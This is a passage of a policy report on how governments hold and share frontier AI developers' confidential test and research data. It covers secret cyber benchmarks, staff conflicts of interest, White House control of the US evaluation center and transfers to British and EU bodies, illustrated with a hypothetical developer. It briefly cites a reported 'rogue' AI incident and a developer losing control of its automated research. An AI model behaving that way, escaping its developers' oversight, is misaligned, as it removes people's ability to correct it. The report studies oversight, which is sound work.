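The pattern is consistent with the reported security motive, because an unreleased American model involves a developer's secrets and Kimi K3 does not. It also benefits American companies, whose weaknesses stay private while the government publishes those of a Chinese rival. The public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right, but it is evidence against a short pause. The order gave agencies until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework, and the Associated Press was still reporting the halt on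 8 November, 14 weeks later.

The halt also lacks the safeguards of formal classification. Obama's order forbids officials to classify information to hide an administrative mistake, prevent embarrassment or restrain competition, and it lets people who hold classified information challenge its classification. Those rules do not apply to an unclassified report that officials decline to publish.

### How much secrecy testing needs

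Published tests can help attackers. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that offensive cyber benchmarks could show malicious groups how to evaluate and improve their own systems. Test questions also have to be new to the models, as Scale's policy chief said of DualChem. These are good reasons to keep the questions and attack methods secret. They are weaker reasons to hide a score, and they do not apply to the rules for deciding who gets a review.

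Scores may also be sensitive because a foreign intelligence service could use a ranking of unreleased models by hacking ability to choose which company to steal from first. But developers publish their own cyber results when they release a model, so the ranking is most useful to such a service in the weeks before release. The government could publish it after that.

Developers may also cooperate more readily if they know that embarrassing results will stay private, but the British experience gives this only limited support. The UK institute published its findings on Mythos and Astra without the attack methods, and both developers had continued to send it models after earlier reports. The friction reported since September was about which government should test first.

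A columnist in Semafor's *View* defended the White House on different grounds. He argued that there was not yet much to hide, because nobody can certify a model as safe, and that the review mainly gives the government a head start on new capabilities, including offensive ones it would want to keep private. This supports secrecy about capabilities, but the immaturity of the science is a reason for openness about the tests, because new tests are more likely to contain mistakes that outsiders could find.

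Critics often compare the order with other kinds of safety review. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump's new AI executive order* cites drug approvals, vehicle safety and environmental permits, which combine published criteria, public comment and records that courts or independent experts can eventually examine. The comparison is incomplete because publishing a hacking test could help attackers, unlike publishing a crash test. Export controls on computer chips are a closer comparison because they also involve foreign adversaries. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes copying their public thresholds, such as processor speed. Officials would keep the hacking tests classified but publish a threshold for computing power or capability, so developers would know whether to expect a review.

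Computing power is a crude guide to a model's hacking ability, since a small model trained on security work might outperform a larger general one. A computing-power threshold would therefore be seriously flawed as a final standard, but it would be tolerable as a first screen if officials could still ask to see models below it.

Congress is the obvious outside check on a classified process, since its members can read classified material, but that check may be weak at present. Banco and Landay (2026) reported in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* that intelligence sharing with Congress on Iran and other threats had slowed and sometimes stopped temporarily, according to eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter. The report was not about AI, but the same committees would have to ask the same agencies about the benchmark.

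In the voluntary accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors will check the companies' models and controls but have no role in checking the NSA's benchmark.

Such a check becomes more necessary as the consequences of a score grow. For now, a designation leads to a request that a company can refuse. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that House members proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" on 23 July that would let federal authorities halt AI models. If a law like that relied on the benchmark, Larkmoor could lose a product because of two badly marked tasks that it was not allowed to see.

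### The Federation of American Scientists' remedies

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. Under the order, three departments develop the benchmark together, so the director does not set the standard alone. The objection still has force, because all three belong to the executive branch and the director makes the final decision.

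The federation's first remedy is to bring in assessors from federally funded research and development centers, independent organisations that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names four candidates: a MITRE center for national security, a center at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Their staff could work with classified material and do not depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud services under the FedRAMP programme. An assessor who re-marked Larkmoor's 50 tasks could have caught the two errors.

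The extra step would take time and money. The federation replies that the centers already have contracts with the Defense Department, secure buildings and qualified staff. This addresses the cost better than the delay. If an assessor needed ten of the 30 days, the agencies would have a third less time with the model, unless they all worked at the same time.

A harder problem is that these centers are independent of developers but not of the agencies they would be checking. The Defense Department pays for much of their work, and the NSA sponsors the center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. A separate proposal by the federation, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda at the Department of Commerce*, could help. It recommends a new research center under the Commerce Department that could recruit from the same pool as industry and would not depend on the Pentagon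 for its budget. The center does not exist yet, and Congress, which allows the existing institute $10 million a year, would have to pay for it.

The second remedy is for NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This seems easy to accept. A list of required security measures would reveal little to an adversary, and it would let a rural hospital see why it did not get a model that a large bank received. Officials would also find it harder to choose partners as a political favour.

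Neither remedy would entitle Larkmoor to its own results. But the framework is voluntary, so Larkmoor could agree to join only if officials promise it an unclassified summary of every flaw found in its model, the names of the agencies that will have access, and permission to disclose that the review took place. Officials could grant all three without revealing any test questions.

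## Staff, conflicts of interest and political control

Even if Larkmoor knew which agencies had access to its file, it would know little about the people who open it. Anyone able to notice that the company left 500 routine jobs out of its count has probably counted such jobs at an AI company, perhaps at Larkmoor or one of its rivals, and can usually earn far more by returning to the industry. An institute that hired nobody from the industry would avoid most conflicts of interest, but its staff might take the 24% figure at face value.

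### Moves between the institutes and the companies

The Commerce Department appointed Elizabeth Kelly, a former economic adviser to Biden, as the American institute's first director in February 2024, according to TIME. She left a year later, after overseeing the agreements that gave the institute early access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She now heads beneficial deployments at Anthropic, according to *Elizabeth Kelly*, a biography published by the conference organiser Concordia. No public evidence suggests that she favoured Anthropic in office or took OpenAI's secrets with her, but OpenAI could reasonably ask which of its files she had read.

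Others moved from the companies into government. In 2024 NIST announced that Paul Christiano would be the institute's head of AI safety. He had led OpenAI's work on model alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. He still held the government post in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director.

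In Britain, the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously worked on governance at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. Transformer reported that Leung also advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. Moves from the institute to AI developers are harder to trace because the decisions British departments publish about officials' new jobs mostly concern senior officials, and few testers are that senior.

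Even less is publicly documented about the EU AI Office. The office has hired technical specialists on fixed-term contracts, so many of them will need other work within a few years. The Commission publishes an annual list of former officials whose new jobs it has assessed, but the list covers only senior officials. There seem to be no well-documented staff moves between the office and model developers.

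Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was managing director of Scale AI when Trump picked him for the post in December 2024, according to Axios (2024). The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group that tracks officials' business ties, notes that Scale's clients included Google, Meta and OpenAI. It also counts seven Defense Department contracts, worth $12.3 million, that Scale has won during Trump's second term. These facts are a reason to ask whether Kratsios influenced the awards, but not evidence that he did. Scale signed its CRADA with the center in February 2025, a month before the Senate confirmed him. He has since reportedly gained a say in running the center, so any decision about renewing that agreement deserves more scrutiny.

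### Conflicts of interest in office

Section 208 of the US federal criminal code makes it a crime for federal employees to work personally and substantially on a particular matter that would affect their own finances. The ban also covers matters affecting the finances of a spouse, a minor child, or a company with which the employee is negotiating for a job. A tester who starts job talks with Larkmoor must therefore stop working on its file at once. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or five years for a wilful breach.

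An exemption lets an employee hold up to $15,000 of a company's publicly traded shares and still work on a matter involving that company. It doesn't cover private shares, so a tester with $5,000 of stock in a private developer has to sell it, get a waiver or stay away from the company's data. Private shares can be hard to sell quickly.

Even after selling their shares, employees should normally avoid matters involving anyone they worked for in the past year, under a separate ethics regulation. Suppose an engineer called Dana leaves Larkmoor on 1 March 2026, sells her shares and joins the center in April. She would normally not work on Larkmoor's files until March 2027, by which time the company would have sent all four quarterly files for 2026. Ethics officials could let her start sooner if the government's need for her outweighed doubts about her impartiality. The center would hire her partly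 because she could immediately read the files of Larkmoor's rivals and compare them with what she remembers from Larkmoor.

A small institute has few people to replace staff who are kept off a file. Transformer put the British institute's staff at more than three times the American center's, which implies that the center has roughly 30 people. If only four of those people understood how companies account for computing power, keeping two of them off a file would leave two who could check it.

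The British and EU rules rely more on disclosure and discipline. British civil servants must declare relevant business interests and shareholdings to their department and follow its instructions. EU officials may not handle a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence, and candidates must disclose such interests before the Commission hires them.

### After they leave

Section 207 of the US criminal code limits what former officials may do for a new employer, but hardly limits whom they may work for. A former official who worked personally and substantially on a matter involving a specific company may never contact the federal government on another party's behalf to influence that matter. The ban lasts two years for matters that were only under the official's responsibility in their last year in government. Senior officials also may not lobby their old department on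 any matter for a year after leaving.

If Dana reads Larkmoor's file and then joins a rival, section 207 would stop her from arguing with the center about Larkmoor on the rival's behalf, but it would let her advise the rival on its computing budget from her first day. Congress wrote the section to prevent former officials from exploiting their influence in government, while Larkmoor fears that Dana will exploit what she learned there.

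Britain's business appointment rules address that fear more directly. Even a junior civil servant must seek permission to take a new job if they have had access to commercially sensitive information about the new employer's competitors. This would usually cover a tester who had seen several companies' models and wanted to join one of them. The department can impose a waiting period or limit the work, for up to two years after departure in the most senior cases.

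An advisory committee called ACOBA reviewed the most senior cases until the government closed it in October 2025. The Civil Service Commission took over its work on senior civil servants, while departments continued to decide the other cases. The main weakness remains that ignoring the rules is not an offence. A department could try to enforce them through the employment contract, but the main risk for someone who breaks them is damage to their reputation.

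The EU has the strongest rules on paper. Former officials must tell the Commission about any new job they intend to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their last three years of work there and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can forbid it or attach conditions. If it doesn't decide within 30 working days, the job counts as approved, so a tester could join a developer because an overworked personnel office missed the deadline.

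A waiting period protects acceleration data better than most other secrets. If Larkmoor's chip-hour figures are useful to a rival for about a year, a 12-month wait removes most of the advantage of hiring Dana. It would do less to protect what she knows about how the company organises its research, which changes more slowly.

### Whether the duty of secrecy lasts

The Trade Secrets Act probably does not bind people who have left government. It applies to anyone "being an officer or employee of the United States", and the words "is or was" appear only in the part about people whom private firms have lent to an agency. On a plain reading, a NIST scientist who resigned and then disclosed a developer's confidential data would not break this law, whereas a former exchange worker might.

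Other laws fill much of the gap. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to ten years in prison for anyone who passes on a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, knowing that this will injure the owner. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, Larkmoor could sue the scientist, and also the new employer if it knew or should have known where the figures came from. Either case requires proof that the scientist disclosed or used the secret. The 2016 law also forbids judges to stop a person from taking a job merely because of what they know.

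Britain and the EU have fewer gaps here because Britain's duty of confidence and the EU Treaty's secrecy rule both continue after employment ends. In the United States, before officials open its file, Larkmoor can ask each of them to sign a non-disclosure agreement that still applies after they resign. Federal law requires such an agreement to preserve the right to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general.

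### Two directors in three months

Political control poses a different problem, since officials who replace the managers of an institute can also change how it uses the data it holds. Sources differ on whether Burns was the center's director for a few days in April 2026 or never quite became director. Chris Fall, who had led the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took the post instead and resigned on 20 July.

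*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the Commerce Department's account of the first change, which was that Burns was still "in the onboarding process" when the department chose Fall. MeriTalk summarised a contrary account in the Washington Post, and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* gave a blunter version. The table compares the wording of these accounts and of Ro Khanna's letter to Lutnick.

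| Source | Burns, April 2026 | Fall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce officials, in Mitchell and Axios | The department "decided to move in a different direction" | The appointment "was always intended to be temporary" |
| Associated Press | "hired and then fired within days" | Lasted "a few months before he resigned" |
| Transformer | The White House "stepped in to remove" him "four days into his tenure" | Still in post when the article appeared |
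| MeriTalk, on the Post's report about Burns | "asked to resign" | "resigning from his role" |
| Straight Arrow News | "pushed out" over "his ties to Anthropic" | "confirmed his resignation" |
| Khanna, for the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats | "ousted just four days into his tenure" | "resigned", but later in the letter "abruptly ousted", citing public reporting |

It matters to developers whether Burns had started work, because a director four days into the job might have opened several companies' files, while someone still filling in forms would probably have had no access to them. The government does not appear to have said whether he had started. The timing of his removal gave officials little opportunity to show whether they could have managed his ties to Anthropic by ordinary means, such as having him sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the company.

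Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, and the Post also linked it to his past employer. Christiano kept his job despite his years at OpenAI, which is consistent with the objection being to Anthropic and not to industry experience in general. The comparison is imperfect because Christiano had left OpenAI several years earlier and was not the director.

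The claim that Fall's appointment was always temporary is hard to reconcile with the department's announcement in April. A spokesman said at the time that Fall would serve as "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, but did not mention a limited term. Officials may have agreed to one privately with him. Khanna's suggestion that the White House removed Fall relies on other reporting, and Fall's own reasons are not public.

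Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, has been acting director since Fall left. He had become head of NIST three weeks earlier and still runs all of NIST. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, wrote that the resignation left federal AI oversight without a permanent head. The Commerce Department told Axios that it expected to name a successor within weeks, but the Associated Press found that none had been named by 8 November, 16 weeks later.

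Unwritten promises can be lost when officials leave. If Fall had told Larkmoor in June that only four officials would see its file, Raman might never have heard of the promise, and a memorandum that omitted it would not help. The files may be just as secure under an acting director, provided that permanent staff still manage access.

### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported, according to Reuters, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. The officials, who were not named, would answer to Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the center's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

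According to a senior Commerce official in the same report, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the center. That would have been around April, the month Burns was removed. By this account, both men were already helping to manage the center in June, when Cairncross and others reportedly told it to pause its public reports.

On 8 November the Associated Press described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. This may be an intermediate stage of the October plan or a substitute for it. Neither report shows that anyone has moved a developer's file.

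The change still weakens the practical limits on who sees developers' data. A White House official who reads Larkmoor's table has the same legal duty as a NIST official not to publish it, but far more reasons to use it, for example in trade talks or when choosing which companies attend a summit. A developer with a CRADA could argue that showing its secrets to White House staff breaches the statute's ban on disclosure, though one with only an MOU would have a weaker argument. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff, so a journalist could not use it to get the table from them. This would suit Larkmoor, but it would be harder for the public to learn how the staff had used the figures.

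The White House also coordinates with agencies that have their own interests in the companies. In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The Pentagon has been in litigation with Anthropic, and the FTC is investigating several developers. No public evidence shows that the force sees the center's test data, but developers have reason to ask for written assurance that it will not.

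Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also argued that the administration's choice of national-security officials gives consumer protection and civil rights less priority. Political control could therefore harm companies that are out of favour or spare those in favour, and the public would lose in both cases.

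### When the government is fighting the company

Anthropic's dispute with the administration shows that information a developer shares in cooperation can quickly become evidence against it. According to The Spokesman-Review's *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, the company gave officials a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos early, and they approved it. It later disclosed that about 50 more had received access. Among the additional names, officials found a South Korean telecommunications company that they suspected of links to China. Anthropic quickly cut off its access.

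Two unnamed White House officials said that when Amazon reported a security weakness in Anthropic's new model in June, the administration saw it as the latest in a series of lapses. The administration imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model three days after its wide release. A person close to Anthropic disputed parts of this account, saying that the company had not withheld any partner's name and had first heard of possible export controls that Friday.

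Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also reported conflicting accounts from the two sides. A source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the problem, while a White House official said the administration's hands were tied. The official called the Pentagon dispute completely unrelated.

The center was involved in this dispute but did not control it. It sits in the Commerce Department, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Lutnick imposed the controls. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision to impose the controls. According to the Daily Signal's report on Fall's resignation, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested both the company's earlier safeguards and its new ones. The department lifted the controls after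 about two weeks, so the center's access may have helped the company.

Even so, the customer list is a warning for anyone holding acceleration data. Anthropic shared it to get approval for a release, and officials then built a case against the company from later additions to the list. In a similar dispute with Larkmoor, an official might cite the jump from 10% to 24% as proof that the company was losing control of its research. Even if the figure were accurate, the concern sincere and the government right to act, Larkmoor would conclude that it would have been safer to send nothing.

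Political control is a more serious danger to custody than staff conflicts of interest, at least in the United States. A tester who joins a rival may remember a few numbers, and the company can sue if it can prove misuse. A government can use all the data without telling anyone, and existing law hardly restricts this. The British institute is also close to the centre of government. The July 2026 reorganisation moved it from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, and its technology chief advises the prime minister. The law of confidence gives developers in Britain somewhat better grounds to object if officials reuse their data, but no comparable feud with a developer has tested it.

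### In defence of industry hires and White House attention

For now, most people who understand frontier models work at the companies that develop them. The US institute came close to losing its experts in early 2025. Lawfare reported plans to dismiss 497 probationary employees at NIST, and Fortune (2025) noted that most of the institute's staff were still on probation, usually the first year of federal service. If those cuts had gone ahead and the institute had also excluded former company staff, it would have had few people left who could question a developer's figures.

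Directors are easier to find outside the AI industry. Kelly came from economic policy and Fall from the Energy Department. Universities and national laboratories also employ people who can test a model, but few of them have seen how a company logs its automated research, so institutes have the strongest reason to hire from industry when the work involves acceleration data.

Paying departing staff to wait before joining a developer would reduce the conflict of interest without shrinking the pool of recruits. If five testers earning $200,000 left the American center each year, paying each of them for six months would cost $500,000, or 5% of the center's $10 million annual budget. Congress would probably have to authorise the payments.

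One reply to concerns about political control is that an institute without influence cannot protect anyone. Some people told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Transformer's account of the export controls supports the claim about prominence. The center had the technical staff and had tested the model, but officials with better access to the president made the decision.

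The evidence on funding is weaker. Kratsios and Cairncross had reportedly been helping to run the center since about April, but in November its annual allocation was still $10 million. Transformer estimated the center's funding for the year at about $15 million, counting half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Cairncross's office may not offer much stability either. In June Nextgov/FCW's *CISA sees leadership shakeup after infrastructure security chief moves to ONCD* (2026) reported that two of the office's policy officials had left, morale had fallen sharply and more staff were considering leaving.

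Lawmakers have considered moving the center out of NIST. The House's AI Security and Innovation Act would order a study of whether to move it to another Commerce office or to a separate agency within the department. Transformer's sources said some members had also discussed the departments of Energy, War and State, because Commerce's duty to promote business can conflict with safety. A move to the War Department would be unlikely to reassure Anthropic. A statute could protect the center's director more directly than a move by setting a fixed term and requiring the government to give reasons for dismissal.

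Until Congress acts, a developer signing an agreement can ask the center to promise to tell it whenever the officials who hold its file begin reporting to a different office, even informally, and to get its consent before the file moves with them. If the center refused, Larkmoor could still keep the only copy of its quarterly figures and let the center's officials read them on a screen at the company.

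## Sharing developers' data with allied governments

If Larkmoor keeps the only copy of its figures, it decides which governments see them. Once the American center has a copy, officials there could send it to officials in London, who are not bound by the US Trade Secrets Act. Two governments would then hold the figures, and Larkmoor might have an agreement with only one of them. Even if the center deleted its copy at Larkmoor's request, the British copy would remain. If someone stole the British copy, Larkmoor would find out only if British officials told the center and the center told Larkmoor.

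The two copies can also become inconsistent. Suppose Larkmoor decided in December that its third-quarter count should include the 500 routine jobs, which would change the share of tasks led by AI from 24% to 49%. If nobody sent the correction to London, the two governments would have different figures for the same company.

### The partnership of April 2024

UK technology secretary Michelle Donelan and US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. The UK government promised in its announcement, *UK & United States announce partnership on science of AI safety* (2024), that the two countries would share "vital information" about the capabilities and risks of AI models.

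The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) summarizes the memorandum without giving its full text. The institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluation, look into exchanging staff, and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. They also intended to share information "across the breadth of their activities", subject to national laws and contracts.

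The reference to contracts matters to a developer because a CRADA is a contract, so its secrecy terms would limit what the center may send to London. A promise of secrecy in a non-binding MOU might not count as a limit, and Larkmoor would have to rely on American law instead. The summary contains no rule on asking the developer, marking its data or deleting it.

Information can also travel through staff exchanges. A British tester on loan to the center could read Larkmoor's file in Washington and go home knowing the important figures. The tester may not count as a US employee, in which case the Trade Secrets Act would not apply and the center would need a signed secrecy agreement.

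### Who saw what in the joint tests

The first known exchange of findings about a developer's model came within three months. In June 2024 Anthropic announced that the British institute had tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the American institute. NIST did not announce its own agreement with Anthropic until August, so the American institute received the findings before it had any publicly known agreement with the company. Anthropic presumably consented to the exchange, since it publicised it.

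The joint tests of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of o1 later that year worked differently because, according to US AISI and UK AISI, each institute ran its own tests on the model. OpenAI has separate voluntary agreements with the two institutes, so neither had to get o1 from the other. The institutes shared methods and results, while the models probably stayed on the companies' servers.

Each institute saw at least some of the other's results, since they interpreted them together, but nobody has published a list of what was shared. It is not clear whether the American institute saw the biology findings that the British institute left unpublished. NSA and CISA experts also read o1's transcripts, so a company working with the two institutes was dealing with at least four government bodies.

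The arrangement became harder to follow in 2025, because OpenAI gave British testers its safety monitors' reasoning and prototypes of its safeguards, while American testers examined ChatGPT Agent's security. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) described the American evaluations as "completed in partnership with" the British institute. If the partners read each other's working notes, American officials could have learned details that OpenAI had given only to the British. OpenAI seemed pleased with the work and may well have agreed to such sharing, but neither it nor NIST explained who could see which data.

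### What the Kimi K3 assessment shows

UK AISI and CAISI's most recent published test is of a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

They used two main tests. One was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. Kimi K3 never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5, though Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in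 one of ten attempts.

The assessment shows that the two staffs could agree on tests, run them and publish under both names within a week of a launch. They did this six weeks after the White House had reportedly told the center to pause its public reports. The assessment shows very little about how they would protect a developer's confidential data, because Moonshot had no confidentiality to protect and nobody needed its permission to pass anything from one government to the other. Moonshot later released the weights, according to TechInformed.

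The comparison scores for the American models must have come from special access, because the institutes tested those models with the companies' safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. The assessment attributes every test to both institutes together, so either both had access to these versions or one shared its scores with the other. The companies had little reason to complain, because the comparison made their models look more capable than a Chinese rival's. They might have objected to a comparison that ranked them against each other.

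### The international network

Sharing among many governments has so far involved less sensitive information. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 by ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024), the members are technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

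In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the change as a shift in focus to the science of measurement, with Britain as coordinator. The American and British institutes had also already dropped "safety" from their names.

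The network's first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave it three public tests, of school mathematics, reading comprehension, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. The aim was to learn how to test together, and Singapore AISI reported that the members knew two of the tests were probably too easy for current models.

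The three teams tested the same model, but their scores on the mathematics test differed by more than five percentage points. According to NIST, they shared their code and the model's output logs to find out why, and concluded that small differences in method can have a large effect. If the model had been unreleased, sharing those logs would have meant passing its answers among three governments. Members unwilling to do that may be unable to explain why their results disagree.

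The network has since concentrated on methods. When its members met in Seoul in July 2026, they had just completed their first guidance on good practice for outside evaluators, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The Canadian institute contributed a paper recommending that evaluators be as open as possible about a test's purpose and method, but withhold hacking and weapons datasets and details of successful attacks on safeguards.

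There is no public evidence that any developer's confidential data have passed through the network, and the network's later exercises do not appear to have used unreleased models. This is unsurprising, because a developer would have to trust ten legal systems at once, and one member, the European Commission, can fine it.

Agreements between pairs of countries are a more likely route. In October 2026 Britain and Canada announced a renewed partnership that includes sharing information on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and coordinating evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). A month later Britain and Norway agreed to explore exchanging knowledge on the same subjects (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). A developer that agrees to let the US government share its data with Britain should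 therefore ask whether Britain may share it with Canada and Norway.

### The rules for passing data on

A developer's consent is the clearest permission for sharing its data with an allied government. The argument that the Trade Secrets Act allows transfers between American agencies is much weaker for transfers abroad, and written consent removes the doubt about whether they are legal. The consent should name the recipient and the purpose, and should rule out any further release without a new request.

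Intelligence agencies have a stricter custom, originator control, under which a recipient may not pass information on without the agreement of whoever supplied it. If this custom applied to Larkmoor's table, British officials would probably treat the center as the originator, because the center sent them the file. They could then pass it on with the center's permission, without contacting Larkmoor. Larkmoor's agreement should therefore require the center to ask Larkmoor before giving permission.

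Governments also sign security agreements to protect each other's secrets. The United States and Britain have had one since 1961. The EU signed one with the United States in 2007 and another with Britain in 2020. These treaties require the recipient to protect classified information about as well as the sender does, and generally forbid its release to a third country without consent. They do not normally cover company data that no government has classified. If the NSA tested Larkmoor's model and classified the score, the treaty would protect the score in Britain, but not Larkmoor's own trade secrets.

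The AI Act has its own rule for data leaving the EU. Under the last paragraph of Article 78, the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with authorities outside the EU if three conditions hold:

- the exchange is necessary;
- it complies with international and trade agreements;
- the other country has an arrangement with the EU or the member state that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

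The paragraph does not require the developer's consent, but it refers to "regulatory authorities", and neither the American center nor the British institute regulates anyone. Larkmoor's lawyers could argue that the AI Office may not use this paragraph to send its file to either of them. The Commission does not seem to have published any confidentiality arrangement with Britain or the United States for AI Act data.

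### Larkmoor's file from Washington to London to Brussels

Suppose Larkmoor sends its third-quarter table to the center in October 2026 under an MOU. The center's British colleagues ask for the table in November, and the AI Office asks them for a copy in December.

| Step | Permission needed | Protection lost | Protection gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkmoor to Washington | Larkmoor's own decision | Control over copies | Trade Secrets Act; FOIA Exemption 4; notice before a public release |
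| Washington to London | Larkmoor's written consent, or a clear legal basis for disclosure to a foreign government | The American criminal penalty for officials who leak; the right to notice | A claim for damages against the British government; a British exemption for other states' confidences |
| London to Brussels | Larkmoor's consent, and the center's under originator control | Distance from a regulator that can impose fines | Article 78, including its duty to delete |

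An official who emails the table to London after Larkmoor refuses the November request may be committing a crime. If Larkmoor agrees, the British institute owes it a duty of confidence, because the officials know the figures are secret. Section 27 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act also exempts confidential information obtained from another state, though the public interest can override the exemption. However, the institute could then pass the table to GCHQ without telling Larkmoor, and only custom and good relations would lead it to ask the center first.

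Sending the table to Brussels changes more. If London sent it without consent, Larkmoor could sue for breach of confidence, but the AI Office would still have read it. Article 91 requires a formal request to state its purpose. The office would have made no such request, so Larkmoor would find it harder to object to later uses of the data or to argue that the office should delete it.

The transfer could also get around any exemption for a system Larkmoor built only for its own researchers. Once the office had the table, it would know what Larkmoor measures and could draft a precise request about any model the company sells in Europe.

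The center would probably refuse permission, since its instructions include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign regulation. Larkmoor would be better off dealing with Brussels directly, because it could then mark the figures as secret, explain how it counts tasks and insist on a written statement of purpose.

### When the allies disagree

A dispute between allies can stop sharing before any of these rules matter. In September 2026 the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British institute. The office's head, Sean Cairncross, was reportedly also helping to run the American center. An official justified the policy by saying "Because they're American companies", according to Stan, and said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

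The policy was hard to predict from past practice. Anthropic had also limited the earlier Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, as Ticong pointed out, yet the British institute had tested it. Anthropic told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

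On 12 October, 18 days after Politico reported the White House's request, Narayan announced that Britain would again be able to test leading models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he had lobbied for the reversal and credited a recent summit with King Charles III with helping the talks. Lobbying and a summit are a thin basis for a testing programme. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says the operating model of Britain's government institute, which revolves around access before release, had been under threat. The Next Web reported that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British AI strategy that relies on the government institute beyond the next two years "unserious".

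McBride's prediction may prove too gloomy, since the institute regained access within weeks. But the episode matters for custody as well as testing, because a government can stop sending new data during a quarrel but cannot take back what it has already sent. If Washington and London fell out in 2027, a British government that the center no longer trusted would still have its copy of Larkmoor's table, even though Larkmoor had no part in the dispute.

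### Are the gains worth it?

The usual argument for sharing is that it avoids duplicated testing. Sharing lets two institutes build one set of tests instead of two, but there is less reason to avoid running the tests twice, since disagreement between teams can be useful. The American and British hacking tests of o1 gave different results in 2024, and either alone would have been misleading. The institutes could compare results because the developer had given both of them the model, so neither needed to pass data to the other.

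The need to warn allies is a stronger reason to share data. If an American developer were losing control of its automated research, the British government would want to know before the effects reached British networks. But the warning need not include the developer's whole file. "A developer reports that AI's share of its research more than doubled in a quarter" might be enough for British officials to ask the right questions. They might guess which developer it was, since few companies could fit that description, but they would not see its chip-hour figures.

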